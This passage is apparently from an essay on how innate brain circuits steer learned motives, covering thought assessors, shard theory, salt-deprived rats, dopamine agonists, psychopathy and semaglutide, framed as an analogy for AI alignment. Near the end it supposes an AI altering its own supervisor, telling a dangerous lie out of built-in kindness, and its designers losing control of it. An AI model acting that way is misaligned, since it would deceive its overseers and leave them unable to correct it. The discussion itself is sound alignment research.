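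### How much a lifetime of reward could specify

A rough calculation lets us compare the size of this signal with how much a person learns. The inputs are assumptions chosen for convenience, so only very large differences are meaningful. Twenty years of 16-hour waking days come to about 4.2 × 10⁸ seconds. If one channel of reward carried 1 bit a second, it would deliver that many bits by age 20, or about 53 megabytes. A thousand independent channels would deliver 4.2 × 10¹¹ bits, or about 53 gigabytes.

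The human cortex has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. One channel would supply a single bit for every 240,000 synapses, and a thousand channels would supply one for every 240. Neither would be enough to set the strength of each synapse separately. The senses could come much closer, because each eye sends about a million nerve fibres to the brain. At the same arbitrary rate of 1 bit a second, the fibres from both eyes would deliver about 8 × 10¹⁴ bits over the same period.

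So most of the knowledge stored in the cortex has to come from something other than reward. People learn what a face looks like, or how a sentence usually ends, mainly from the faces and sentences they encounter. Reward can then select among the things they have learned, so a signal far too small to specify a person's knowledge may still be large enough to influence how they use it. Picking one item out of a million takes only about 20 bits, so even the single channel could in theory carry enough information for about 21 million such choices in 20 years.

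Several of the assumptions could be badly wrong. A rate of 1 bit a second may be too high, since most seconds bring no reward, and when the innate circuits repeat a reward in the same situation, it gives the learner little new information. Nicolas Tritsch, a neuroscientist at McGill University, told The Transmitter that background changes in dopamine can overshadow the response to reward, which would lower the rate further. The channels probably aren't independent either, because the activity of the neurons recorded in the maze rose and fell closely together. Any bits that come from learned predictions also don't count as the supervisor's.

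Other errors would make the calculation understate the importance of reward. Supplying one bit per synapse would take about 240,000 independent channels, and the human midbrain has several hundred thousand dopamine neurons, so anatomy alone doesn't rule this out. Many synapses may also be redundant, in which case the cortex holds much less than 10¹⁴ bits of learned content. Innate circuits can also influence the learner without using dopamine, for instance by turning the eyes toward a face, which changes the cortex's visual input.

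The figure of 20 bits also makes reward look more capable than it is, because it assumes that the supervisor can select a learned item directly. Dopamine can only strengthen or weaken connections that were recently active, and thousands of them may have been active when the reward came. To single out the right item, the innate circuits have to deliver reward when that item is active and withhold it when other items are, without being able to read what the cortex has learned.

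## How simple circuits can attach motivation to concepts they cannot represent

In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines someone making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Marblestone thinks much of the resulting shame comes from innate circuits, even though those circuits contain nothing about scientists or professional reputations. The genome can't wire them to the concept of a scientist, a friend or a spider, because the cells that will represent each concept aren't fixed in advance. Marblestone treats this as a version of the *symbol grounding problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how a thinking system connects abstract symbols to the things they stand for.

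To solve this problem, Byrnes proposes the thought assessor, which uses input from the cortex to predict one particular response of the steering subsystem. The inputs useful for this prediction differ from person to person, but the output always has the same meaning, such as "the heart is about to race". Innate circuits can therefore apply rules to the output without representing the concept that produced it.

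### From a scuttling shape to the thought of a spider

In Byrnes's spider example, a crude detector in the superior colliculus makes the heart race. Even this step is partly conjecture. Byrnes suspects that a similar detector for snakes responds mainly to slithering, but says he can't prove it because studies of snake fear almost always use still photographs.

An assessor then learns to predict the racing heart. It receives signals from many cortical neurons, along with a copy of the command that the steering subsystem sends to the heart. A simple learning rule is enough to show how this could work. With *xᵢ* for the activity of cortical signal *i* and *wᵢ* for the weight that the assessor gives it, the prediction is

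*p* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

If *d* is the command that the steering subsystem actually sends, each weight then changes by

η × (*d* − *p*) × *xᵢ*

where η (eta) sets the speed of learning.

Suppose there are only two cortical signals, one for "spider" and one for "garden shed", each equal to 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at 0, η is 0.5, and the person meets a spider on every other visit to the shed.

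| Visit to the shed | Prediction | Command to the heart | New weight on "spider" | New weight on "shed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No spider | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| No spider | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

With more visits, the weight on "spider" approaches 1 and the weight on "shed" approaches 0. The assessor now responds to the cells that represent spiders, although no innate instruction specified where those cells were. This required only some connection to them and a steering signal that tended to arrive when they were active.

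The same cells become active when the person thinks of a spider, so the assessor predicts a racing heart then too. Byrnes suggested in 2020 that imagining something produces a weaker signal than expecting it. If the thought activates the spider cells at 0.4 instead of 1, a fully trained assessor predicts 0.4, and the heart speeds up a little.

This creates a difficulty, because no spider appears after the thought. If *d* were 0 each time, a few minutes of thinking about spiders would erase what the assessor had learned. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem usually accepts the prediction when it has no information of its own. In the formula, *d* then equals *p*, so the error is 0 and the weights stay the same. When the subsystem's own senses or other assessors conflict with the prediction, it overrules the prediction and the assessor learns from the difference.

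Byrnes proposes that hundreds or thousands of assessors may together give the steering subsystem a scorecard for each thought. One might predict goosebumps, another tears, another a sweet taste. Innate circuits combine the scorecard with what they detect directly, such as pain or hunger, and produce bodily responses and a *valence*, an overall judgement of whether the thought is good or bad. A thought with high valence persists and can direct action, while the cortex replaces one with low valence. So if the person thinks of reaching behind a box in the shed and this brings spiders to mind, the plan may lose its appeal and give way to a plan to fetch a torch.

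This mechanism also lets the learner deliberately trigger the supervisor's responses. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone can cry on demand by picturing kittens shivering in the rain.

### From spiders to friends

The spider case is easy because an innate detector already responds to something close to the concept. Attaching motivation to friendship takes more steps. Byrnes's best-developed social example, as Marblestone tells it, is laughter, which many biologists think evolved as a signal of play. Byrnes believes that circuits in the hypothalamus detect mild signs of danger in an otherwise safe animal, as when a playmate bats at it, and that this is why a baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo. As the child grows, an assessor learns to predict the same response from more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke about an awkward dinner.

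Marblestone reports that researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. He also cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the animals meet again. An assessor could learn to predict such a signal from the cortex's representation of other mice. But these findings are about the innate signals and don't show that the rest of the chain exists. The chain from company to a particular friend, or from there to admiration for a scientist, is also much longer than the chain from a scuttling shape to a spider.

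### What Byrnes has changed since 2020

Byrnes has kept the idea that steering signals teach the cortex to anticipate them, but he has changed the proposed mechanism several times. In the original version of *Inner alignment in the brain*, he proposed that the cortex releases stress hormones more or less directly. He now proposes that the cortex recommends the response to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which may or may not carry it out, so the innate circuits have more control.

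He also had trouble explaining why the cortex would learn to start a response in advance. He first thought that predicting a stress hormone might be enough to release it. But the cortex could predict the hormone just as accurately by expecting something else to release it, as a person with a limp arm can predict that the arm will rise because someone else is about to lift it. So he proposed that the steering subsystem rewards the cortex for having already issued the right command, but he withdrew that idea too in June 2021.

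In this theory, the steering signal works as a correct answer, not a reward. The brainstem's correction of a circuit that failed to trigger salivation in time works the same way. The difference between *d* and *p* gives each assessor the direction and size of its prediction error.

The proposed location of the theory's central component has also changed. Byrnes favoured the amygdala in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, a 2020 post that he now marks as deprecated. Six months later he preferred the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, and later still a loop through the anterior insula, a region of cortex important for taste and bodily feelings. Marblestone says the current prediction is mainly the extended striatum. Byrnes deserves credit for changing his mind in public, but a theory is hard to refute by experiment when the location of its central component can change this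 often.

### Unlearning the fear

Exposure therapy can leave people calm in front of a spider. In 2020 Byrnes suggested two explanations, which could both be true. The cortex might learn to call up an innate feeling of safety just as the spider reaction begins. Or the innate circuits might have a built-in rule for adjusting themselves, such as weakening the spider reaction if calm follows within a few seconds. He was confident about the learning in the cortex but unsure whether the innate circuits adjust.

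Experiments on a similar kind of learning suggest that both can matter. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues studied animals that learned to stop fleeing from harmless visual threats. The animals needed certain visual areas of the cortex to learn this, but not afterwards, when the learned behaviour depended on changes in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, a structure below the cortex that can inhibit escape. So the cortex seems to have taught a more primitive structure to hold back an innate reaction, which means that influence between the learner and the circuits below it runs in both directions.

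### A lever that turned attractive overnight

The experiment Byrnes has discussed most is the one Millidge and colleagues described, in which salt-deprived rats approached a lever that they had linked with unpleasant salt water. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with three metal levers, each of which slid out of the wall with its own sound. One lever preceded a squirt of sugar water, another preceded a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea, and the third predicted nothing. The squirts came through a tube implanted in the mouth, because rats won't usually drink anything so salty. Pressing a lever had no effect.

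After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The day after the injections that imitated salt deficiency, the researchers presented the levers without any squirts, so the rats couldn't discover that salt now tasted good.

The rats sniffed, grasped and gnawed the salt lever the first time it appeared. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Over 80 per cent of them also made the mouth movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant, though their mouths were empty. Once their salt levels returned to normal, much of their aversion came back, even though they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution again.

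An ordinary reward learner couldn't make this switch, because every reward it had received in connection with the salt lever was bad. In Byrnes's explanation, an assessor for valence still predicts something unpleasant, while an assessor for taste predicts salt. When the steering subsystem detects a salt deficiency and receives the prediction of salt, it overrules the negative valence. No innate circuit needs to represent levers. In the Reward Bases model, the same switch happens because salt has its own stored value.

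Robinson and Berridge prefer a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the state of the body changes a cue's pull at the moment the animal meets it. Without the term for later events, the formula is roughly

present pull = *r* + log κ

Here *r* is the learned value, and κ (kappa) stands for the state of the brain and body. In the state the rat was trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0. If *r* is −3 and deficiency raises log κ to 5, the pull of the salt lever becomes +2.

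But adding 5 to every cue would raise the meaningless lever from 0 to 5 and make it more attractive than the salt lever. The rats ignored the meaningless lever, so the change must apply only to cues for salt, and something in the brain must identify those cues. Robinson and Berridge attribute the switch to a memory of the saltiness that the lever predicts. Their account therefore needs a component that does much the same job as Byrnes's taste assessor, wherever it is and however it learns. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* seems to need one too. It models reward with a drive that grows as the body moves away from its healthy state. That explains why salt would taste better to a deprived rat, but these rats reacted to a lever before they had tasted anything.

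The rat might instead imagine the taste and use its actual reward circuits to evaluate it. AlphaZero can do something similar, because the rule for checkmate also applies to an imagined board. Byrnes doubts that a brain could, since real reward depends on thousands of pain receptors, hormones and large innate circuits, and the rat can't run all of those on a hypothetical case. His own proposal needs only one learned prediction of salt and one innate measure of salt deficiency.

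The experiment is weaker evidence of planning than Byrnes first thought. In 2020 he described the gnawing as part of a foresighted plan to get salt. He later pointed out that the lever never did anything, so gnawing it couldn't get the rats salt. They wanted the cue itself, which was in front of them, so the result isn't direct evidence about whether an animal can want something it only imagines.

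Earlier experiments in which rats had to act to obtain salt are harder for the theory to explain. Robinson and Berridge cite reports that rats newly deprived of salt did not repeat actions that had earned it until they had tasted salt again while deprived. Other studies found an immediate increase in lever pressing when the lever was distinctively paired with salt. Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) starts from this apparent contradiction. Perhaps seeing a salt cue brings the taste to mind more strongly than thinking of an action does. If so, a change in the supervisor's priorities can immediately redirect the learner toward what is in front of it, but the learner's plans may not change until it has new experience.

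How the new priority reaches behaviour is also unclear. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after strong activity. The combination of the salt lever and salt deficiency raised Fos by 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens, which belongs to the ventral striatum, and by more than 450 per cent in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. This pattern fits a role for dopamine. Yet *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. It also reports that inactivating the region reduced the motivation for salt, and that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt when the animal was short of it. The supervisor may therefore be able to change what an animal wants in ways that dopamine recordings would miss.

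### A standard that the bird learns for itself

Young songbirds judge their own singing against a memory of an older tutor's song. In a 2016 experiment on zebra finches, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues simulated singing mistakes by playing a short burst of noise over one syllable in randomly chosen renditions, and recorded dopamine neurons as the birds sang. Neurons that project to the song-learning part of the striatum fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the noise could have played but didn't.

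No food, water or mate followed a good rendition, so the experiment is fairly direct evidence that dopamine can signal success by a standard the animal had to learn.

Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds something like a thought assessor for how well its song matches its tutor's, and then uses it to train its singing. This fits Byrnes's theory less closely than it may seem, because an assessor learns to predict an innate response, and it isn't obvious which innate response would train it to recognise a good match. The bird could instead have a dedicated place for the tutor's song, with innate wiring that compares the stored song with what the bird hears. That would be a different solution to the grounding problem, in which development fixes where the memory goes and only its contents come from experience. It would work for song because every male zebra finch needs exactly one kind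 of template. As far as anyone knows, the human brain has no such fixed places for what people learn about friends, scientists or mortgages.

### Learning from a reflex

Innate circuits can also guide learning by triggering actions. Keller and Dudman (2025) held mice by the head on a counterweighted platform that the mice could push against with their hind legs, as if jumping. When the mice felt cold, they jumped within seconds without training, and jumping turned the cold off. A cue came before the cold, and within tens of trials the mice learned to jump when the cue came and avoid the cold.

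When the researchers then used light to shut down large areas at the front of the cortex, the mice stopped jumping at the cue but still jumped when the cold arrived. The innate reaction therefore seems to come from below the cortex, while the learned avoidance needs the cortex. Most surprisingly, the mice learned to avoid the cold even if they had never made a successful avoidance jump under the control of the cortex, so they can't have learned by trying out such jumps and repeating the ones that worked. Keller and Dudman propose that the innate jumps served as demonstrations. *Cortical control of innate behavior from subcortical demonstration*, the first version of their preprint, describes how the cortex could learn from periods when the circuits below it controlled behavior.

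This supports the general form of Byrnes's account, in which an innate response teaches the learner to produce the same response earlier. It also means the supervisor's signal carries more information than dopamine recordings would reveal, because a demonstration shows which movement to make, while a reward only marks whether it worked. But the experiment doesn't isolate an assessor. The innate jump also ended the cold, so relief may have reinforced whatever cortical activity came before it. And the mice learned when to make a movement they already knew, which is very different from learning to care about something new.

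Studies disagree about how much the front of the cortex contributes. Keller and Dudman found that sustained activity in the prefrontal cortex was critical for avoidance. *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions* reports that mice learned a basic avoidance task just as fast when researchers used light to inhibit that region. In the public reviews, one reviewer noted that the researchers had checked the inhibition only by examining the tissue, so it may have been weaker than intended. The tasks also differed, and Keller and Dudman shut down a much larger area.

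The subthalamic nucleus, which lies deep below the cortex, is also needed for avoidance but not for escape. *A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain* reports that when this nucleus was inhibited, six mice largely stopped avoiding a signalled threat, yet they escaped rapidly on every trial once the threat arrived. It is therefore probably too simple to say that the cortex anticipates threats and lower circuits react to them.

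### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, proposed a different account called shard theory. Like Byrnes, they think the cortex learns its concepts and the genome can't point to them. But they think ordinary reinforcement connects these concepts to motives, without a separate set of assessors.

Suppose a hungry toddler happens to drink some juice. An innate circuit detects sugar and issues a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts and movements came just before, such as "juice in front of me, so reach". Later rewards strengthen related habits, such as turning round for juice behind her or asking a parent for it. Together these habits make up a "shard", a set of learned influences on her decisions that become active when juice is relevant. Another shard may form around her parents' company, and another around winning games. In Pope and Turner's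 view, an adult's values consist of many such shards, and the adult's decisions result from competition and compromise among them.

A fear of spiders would develop in the same way. The innate reaction brings a negative reward, which weakens the thoughts that led up to it, and backing away brings relief, which strengthens the decision to back away. The fear would be patchy, so someone who has met spiders only in sheds might be careful there but not in the bath.

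Shard theory is attractive because it needs very little machinery beyond what most neuroscientists accept. It also explains why people don't simply pursue reward: their shards formed around things like juice or family, and none of these would motivate a plan to stimulate their own reward circuits. But the salt experiment is hard for it to explain. The rats had never been rewarded with strong salt or experienced a deficiency, so they could not have formed a shard that favoured the salt lever. Pope and Turner could add that innate circuits change the weight of a learned concept according to the body's needs. They would then have to explain how those circuits find the concept, which is the problem Byrnes introduced assessors to solve.

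### Proxy matching

Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain, calls his solution proxy matching. An innate circuit detects a proxy, a crude stand-in for something that matters to the animal. Meanwhile, the cortex learns a model of the world from the senses. The brain then finds a learned concept whose activity correlates with the proxy and transfers the motivation to it. Imprinting is the standard example. A newly hatched gosling attaches itself to a large moving thing nearby, usually its mother, and later recognises and follows her in particular.

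A computer model that Marblestone describes suggests how crude detectors can pick out better concepts. In 2012 Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed that infants have an innate detector for moments when one object makes another move. A system that labels the object causing the movement as a "hand" can learn what hands look like. If it also has an innate detector for faces, it can then use its concept of hands to learn which way people are looking, by assuming that eyes tend to point toward hands. But the model produces only labels, and the idea that the brain transfers a motive from the proxy to the concept remains a hypothesis.

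Cannell and Byrnes both have a crude detector find a learned concept through correlation, but they differ over what happens next. In Byrnes's theory, the assessor keeps predicting what the steering subsystem will do, and the steering subsystem can keep correcting it. In Cannell's, the learned concept can replace the proxy because it is a better guide to what evolution favoured. For example, a grown goose doesn't have to keep checking whether its mother is still the nearest large moving thing.

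### Where the accounts predict different things

Nobody has stated any of the three accounts precisely enough to derive strict predictions, so the table gives what the simplest version of each would imply.

| Situation | Thought assessors | Shard theory | Proxy matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new bodily need makes a disliked thing useful | Its cue can become attractive at once | Little changes until new rewards arrive | Its cue can become attractive at once, if the need acts on the matched concept |
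| The innate detector stops responding to something the concept still covers | The motive fades as the steering subsystem corrects the assessor | The motive depends on which thoughts and actions still bring reward | The motive lasts, because the concept has replaced the detector |
| The animal meets the thing in an unfamiliar setting | The response appears wherever the concept is active, unless the assessor has learned to use the setting too | The response may be absent | The response appears wherever the concept is active |

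The salt experiment bears on the first row and counts against the simplest version of shard theory, but it doesn't help decide between Byrnes and Cannell. On the second row, familiar facts about animals support both sides. When a tone that used to predict a shock keeps coming without one, an animal's fear of the tone usually fades, as Byrnes would expect. But imprinted birds tend to stay attached to whatever they first followed, as Cannell would expect. The brain may well use both arrangements, with lasting replacement for the few things that matter for a whole life and continued correction for everything else.

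In a more direct test, researchers would take an animal that has learned to fear a place where a visual threat appears, then silence the innate detector for that threat. If the fear survives many safe visits, the learned concept probably now sustains it without the detector. If the fear fades, something is still correcting it, and the researchers could look for the source of the correction.

The largest gap in Byrnes's account is direct evidence for assessors. To show that one exists in a mammal, researchers would have to find neurons that predict a particular innate response and show that these neurons take their information from a learned concept. They would then have to activate these neurons when the thing the concept represents is absent, and see whether the innate circuits respond and change the animal's motivation. Hippocampal recordings suggest that rats at a fork in a maze represent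 one path and then the other before they choose, so a task in which animals think about absent things already exists. Researchers would still need to measure what the hypothalamus and brainstem do while the rat considers each path.

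## Checking how reliably the steering works, and where it fails

Innate circuits could have a way of attaching motives to learned concepts and still fail often. The argument's third premise, that the supervisor's signal reliably shapes the learner's goals, raises four questions:

1. How many individuals acquire the motive?
2. Does the motive survive as the learner becomes more capable?
3. Does it survive in surroundings unlike those in which the innate circuits evolved?
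4. Can the learner alter the supervisor?

An engineer would want good answers to all four questions but would probably worry most about the last, because a learner that can alter its supervisor can undo everything else. The questions matter only if the signals cause motives. Recordings alone can't establish that, so the best evidence comes from cases in which someone changed the signals.

### What happens when someone changes the signal

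In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief pulse of current. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, pressed hundreds of times an hour, though the lever brought no food or water. They mostly stopped pressing when the researchers turned the current off. In later experiments by other researchers, some rats starved when they had to choose between food and current.

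An electrode also activates nerve fibres that are only passing through the area, so these experiments can't identify the circuit responsible. But they show that an artificial signal can create a powerful motive, even one that harms the animal.

The evidence from human stimulation consists mostly of isolated cases. Chen and Macosko list despair, shame and extreme generosity among the reported effects of stimulation. The despair occurred in a woman with Parkinson's disease, who became acutely depressed while the current was on and recovered soon after it stopped. The generosity also appeared in Parkinson's patients, whose medication may have contributed.

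That medication has provided evidence from far more people. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Many patients take levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a *dopamine agonist*, which activates dopamine receptors directly. In the DOMINION study, published in 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 medicated patients in the United States and Canada about compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least one of these disorders in 17.1 per cent of patients who took an agonist and 6.9 per cent of those who didn't.

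| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking an agonist |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The published paper gives a gambling rate of 5.0 per cent across all patients, higher than either figure in the table, perhaps because it includes milder cases. Levodopa seems to matter much less than agonists. About 7 per cent of patients who took only levodopa had a disorder, compared with 14 per cent of those who took an agonist without levodopa and 18 per cent of those who took both.

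DOMINION examined patients at a single time and didn't assign their drugs at random. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found a similar difference in Luxembourg, where 15.4 per cent of 253 agonist users had a disorder, against 6.9 per cent of 217 other patients. But in a French study that interviewed patients every year, 52 per cent of 260 agonist users who had no disorder at the start developed one, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A single interview misses people whose disorder has passed or hasn't yet begun.

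The disease itself probably isn't the main cause of these disorders. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* describes a study in which 18 of 103 untreated patients screened positive for at least one of them, about the same rate as healthy people. That is close to DOMINION's figure for agonist users, but screening questionnaires pick up many mild cases, and none of the 103 met the formal criteria for a disorder. People who take agonists for a prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland, develop the same problems. In one comparison cited in *Treatment of Prolactinoma*, 8 per cent of treated patients and none of the controls screened positive for hypersexuality. Case reports suggest that the disorders often end when patients reduce or stop the drug.

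In experiments, untreated Parkinson's patients learned normally from punishment but poorly from reward, and a dopamine agonist reversed the pattern. A gambler on the drug might therefore learn a lot from each win and too little from each loss.

So changing the dopamine signal can change what a capable adult pursues, but a pill can do this as well as an innate circuit can. The signal also isn't the only influence. About five in six agonist users in DOMINION had none of the four disorders, and the disorders were more common among patients in the United States than in Canada, which suggests that surroundings matter too.

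### How many people acquire the motive

Anyone hoping to copy the brain would most want an AI to have concern for other people. The rate of psychopathy, a personality disorder whose sufferers tend to have shallow emotions, feel little remorse and treat others badly, gives some idea of how often that concern fails to develop. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies, with 11,497 adults in total, and found a rate of 4.5 per cent. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent.

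Much of this range comes from how researchers measure psychopathy. The standard instrument is the PCL-R, a 20-item checklist that an assessor scores from an interview and the person's records. The maximum score is 40, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 30. Studies that used the PCL-R or its short version gave a combined rate of 1.2 per cent, while those that used other methods, mostly questionnaires, gave 5.4 per cent.

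Some of the questionnaire studies counted as psychopathic anyone who scored at least two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of people will pass that threshold, whatever the questionnaire measures. Another study set the threshold at one and a half standard deviations, which about 6.7 per cent of people would pass. As Sanz-García and colleagues explain, researchers increasingly treat psychopathy as an extreme form of normal personality, and in that case there is no natural threshold.

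The rate also varies with who is sampled. The combined rate was 1.9 per cent in samples from the general community, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent in samples from companies and professional organisations, though only three studies, with 668 people, covered the last group. The rate was 7.9 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women. The 1.2 per cent figure is probably the best for comparing psychopathy with the absence of a social drive, because it relies on trained assessors, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0 to 3.7 per cent.

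If Byrnes is right that psychopathic traits come from unusual social drives, the learner in these cases may have followed its supervisor well, and the supervisor was unusual. Someone trying to reproduce human kindness would still need both the right drive and a learner that follows it.

At a rate of 1.2 per cent, a group of 100 people chosen at random has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one person who meets the criteria. A village can cope with that, but the danger is greater when such a person has enormous power, or when thousands of copies of one AI system share the same flaw.

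### Whether the motive survives growing ability

Most people keep the same basic drives as they grow far more capable. A toddler can cry for food, while an adult can farm, shop or steal. Growing up is a fairly easy test of the steering, though, because natural selection shaped the steering circuits in animals that grew up. The circuits also change as the learner does. Chen and Macosko cite evidence that puberty and body fat alter the relative strength of innate drives.

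A harder test is a learner whose abilities exceed what natural selection prepared its supervisor to handle. The closest human examples may be people who act on political or religious ideas that took centuries of writing and argument to develop. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death after 46 to 73 days without food, in a campaign to be treated as political prisoners. They could have eaten at any time. Hunger is among the steering subsystem's strongest signals, but it did not make them abandon a demand that no innate circuit could represent.

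Lifelong celibacy is a less extreme case. A monk may feel sexual desire for decades without acting on it, so the supervisor still shapes his feelings but no longer determines his behavior. People who supervise a powerful AI would care mainly about its behavior.

A learner can sometimes use what it has learned to defeat even a strong and ancient drive, as when people starve to death on hunger strike or keep a lifelong vow of celibacy. Both are very rare, so they aren't evidence that innate drives usually fail.

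### Whether any behaviour could count as a failure

Byrnes would say the hunger strikers were still following their steering subsystems. He holds that noble motives also come from innate circuits, so a hunger striker might find the thought of standing by his comrades more rewarding than the thought of food.

This is a plausible account of where motives come from. But if steering succeeds whenever an innate drive is behind an action, then it succeeds both when a man eats and when he starves himself, and it is reliable by definition.

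The claim about the origin of motives can still be tested. If researchers think a particular signal in the hypothalamus makes mice value company, they could raise mice without it. If those mice grew just as attached to their companions, the attachment couldn't depend on that signal. Byrnes could suggest that another drive had taken over, so he would have to say before the experiment which drives could take over.

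Hunger strikers would allow a similar test. If the approval of comrades sustains a hunger strike, strikers who are cut off from their comrades should give up sooner. But the test might not settle much, because Byrnes could reply that imagined approval works nearly as well as real approval.

A test of control has to specify the behaviour, not just a possible motive. For example, we might predict that a hungry person with food in reach will eat within three days. A hunger strike would then count as a failure, even if the motives behind it were innate. Supervising an AI requires this standard because its designers could supply a motive and still lose control of the result. An AI with built-in drives for honesty and kindness, for instance, might tell a dangerous lie out of kindness.

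Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as a set of checks and balances among many opposing drives. This arrangement could stop any single drive from taking over. It also means that knowing all of someone's drives isn't enough to predict what they will do, because that depends on which drive wins.

### New surroundings

Caribou time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants come up earlier, but the caribou still migrate at the same time. Chen and Macosko use this example to show how an innate rule can work as it always has but become harmful when the world changes. They think processed sugar, addictive drugs, sedentary entertainment and social media put people in a similar position.

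Refined food is the most familiar case. In a 2019 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a clinic and eat as much as they liked, with two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on unprocessed food. On the processed diet, people ate about 500 more calories a day and gained nearly a kilogram. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat and fibre, so sugar alone can't explain the difference.

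Contraception lets people have the pleasure and closeness of sex, which innate circuits reward, without having children. Natural selection favored those rewards because they led to reproduction.

If the steering subsystem is the supervisor, people who overeat or use contraception are mostly pursuing what it rewards. Both behaviors are failures of outer alignment, because conditions have changed and pursuing the rewards no longer achieves what they evolved to achieve.

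Addictive drugs interfere with the reward signal itself. They act chemically on the brain's reward circuits, so the user gets the reward without the events that would normally trigger it. The current in Olds and Milner's experiment worked in a similar way. This failure is also much more common than psychopathy. About 29 per cent of adults in the United States meet the criteria for alcohol use disorder at some point in their lives, and 11 per cent in any one year, according to figures cited in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues, 2025). Many of these people still work and care about their families, so drinking has distorted their motives without replacing all of them.

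People made most of these new surroundings themselves, and it took a capable learner to refine sugar, distil spirits and invent the contraceptive pill. This makes it hard to separate the question about growing ability from the question about new surroundings. The same would be true of an AI able to change the world around it.

### Altering the supervisor

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal, and it reduces appetite. Semaglutide, the drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates it. Someone who takes semaglutide to lose weight uses knowledge from the learning subsystem to change a drive that belongs largely to the steering subsystem.

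Semaglutide acts on more than the supervisor. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have GLP-1 receptors, but that GLP-1 drugs also act on the nucleus accumbens, where they affect craving, and on the hippocampus, where they affect responses to places and cues linked with drug use. Semaglutide also slows stomach emptying. A change in behaviour could come from any of these effects.

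Hendershot and colleagues tested whether semaglutide also reduces the desire for alcohol. They randomly assigned 48 adults with alcohol use disorder to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. The dose was 0.25 milligrams for the first four weeks and 0.5 for the next four, with an optional increase to 1 milligram in the last week. Neither the participants nor the people assessing them knew who was getting the drug.

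Participants came to a laboratory stocked with their favourite drink before treatment and again after eight weeks of it. They could earn money by delaying drinking for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they wished. Those on semaglutide drank less and had a lower peak breath alcohol level, with a medium to large effect on both. But the drug didn't make them wait longer or more likely to refuse a drink altogether.

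The results outside the laboratory were mixed. People on semaglutide reported less craving and fewer drinks on the days they drank, and their heavy drinking days declined more over time. But they drank on just as many days, and the average number of drinks per calendar day, a preregistered secondary outcome, didn't differ significantly between the groups. The trial was also short and small, with only 25 people providing complete data for the main laboratory comparison.

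No one in the trial was seeking treatment or trying to drink less. This makes it more likely that the drug changed how much they wanted to drink, rather than just helping them carry out a decision they had already made.

A larger Danish trial of 108 people seeking treatment, all with both obesity and alcohol use disorder, found a clearer benefit. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reports that the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with a weekly dose of 2.4 milligrams of semaglutide and by 26.4 points with a placebo. Participants began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30 and ended with about five on the drug and nine on the placebo, according to Outlook Business' *A Weight-Loss Shot for Alcohol Addiction?*. The trial took place at a single centre. It also did not follow patients after treatment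 stopped, so it can't show whether the change lasts without the drug.

Other results are less encouraging. *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink when they do drink* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a trial that did not meet its main goal, although heavy drinking days and alcohol-related problems declined. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* reports that only 58 of 127 patients finished an earlier trial of exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug. Exenatide didn't reduce drinking overall.

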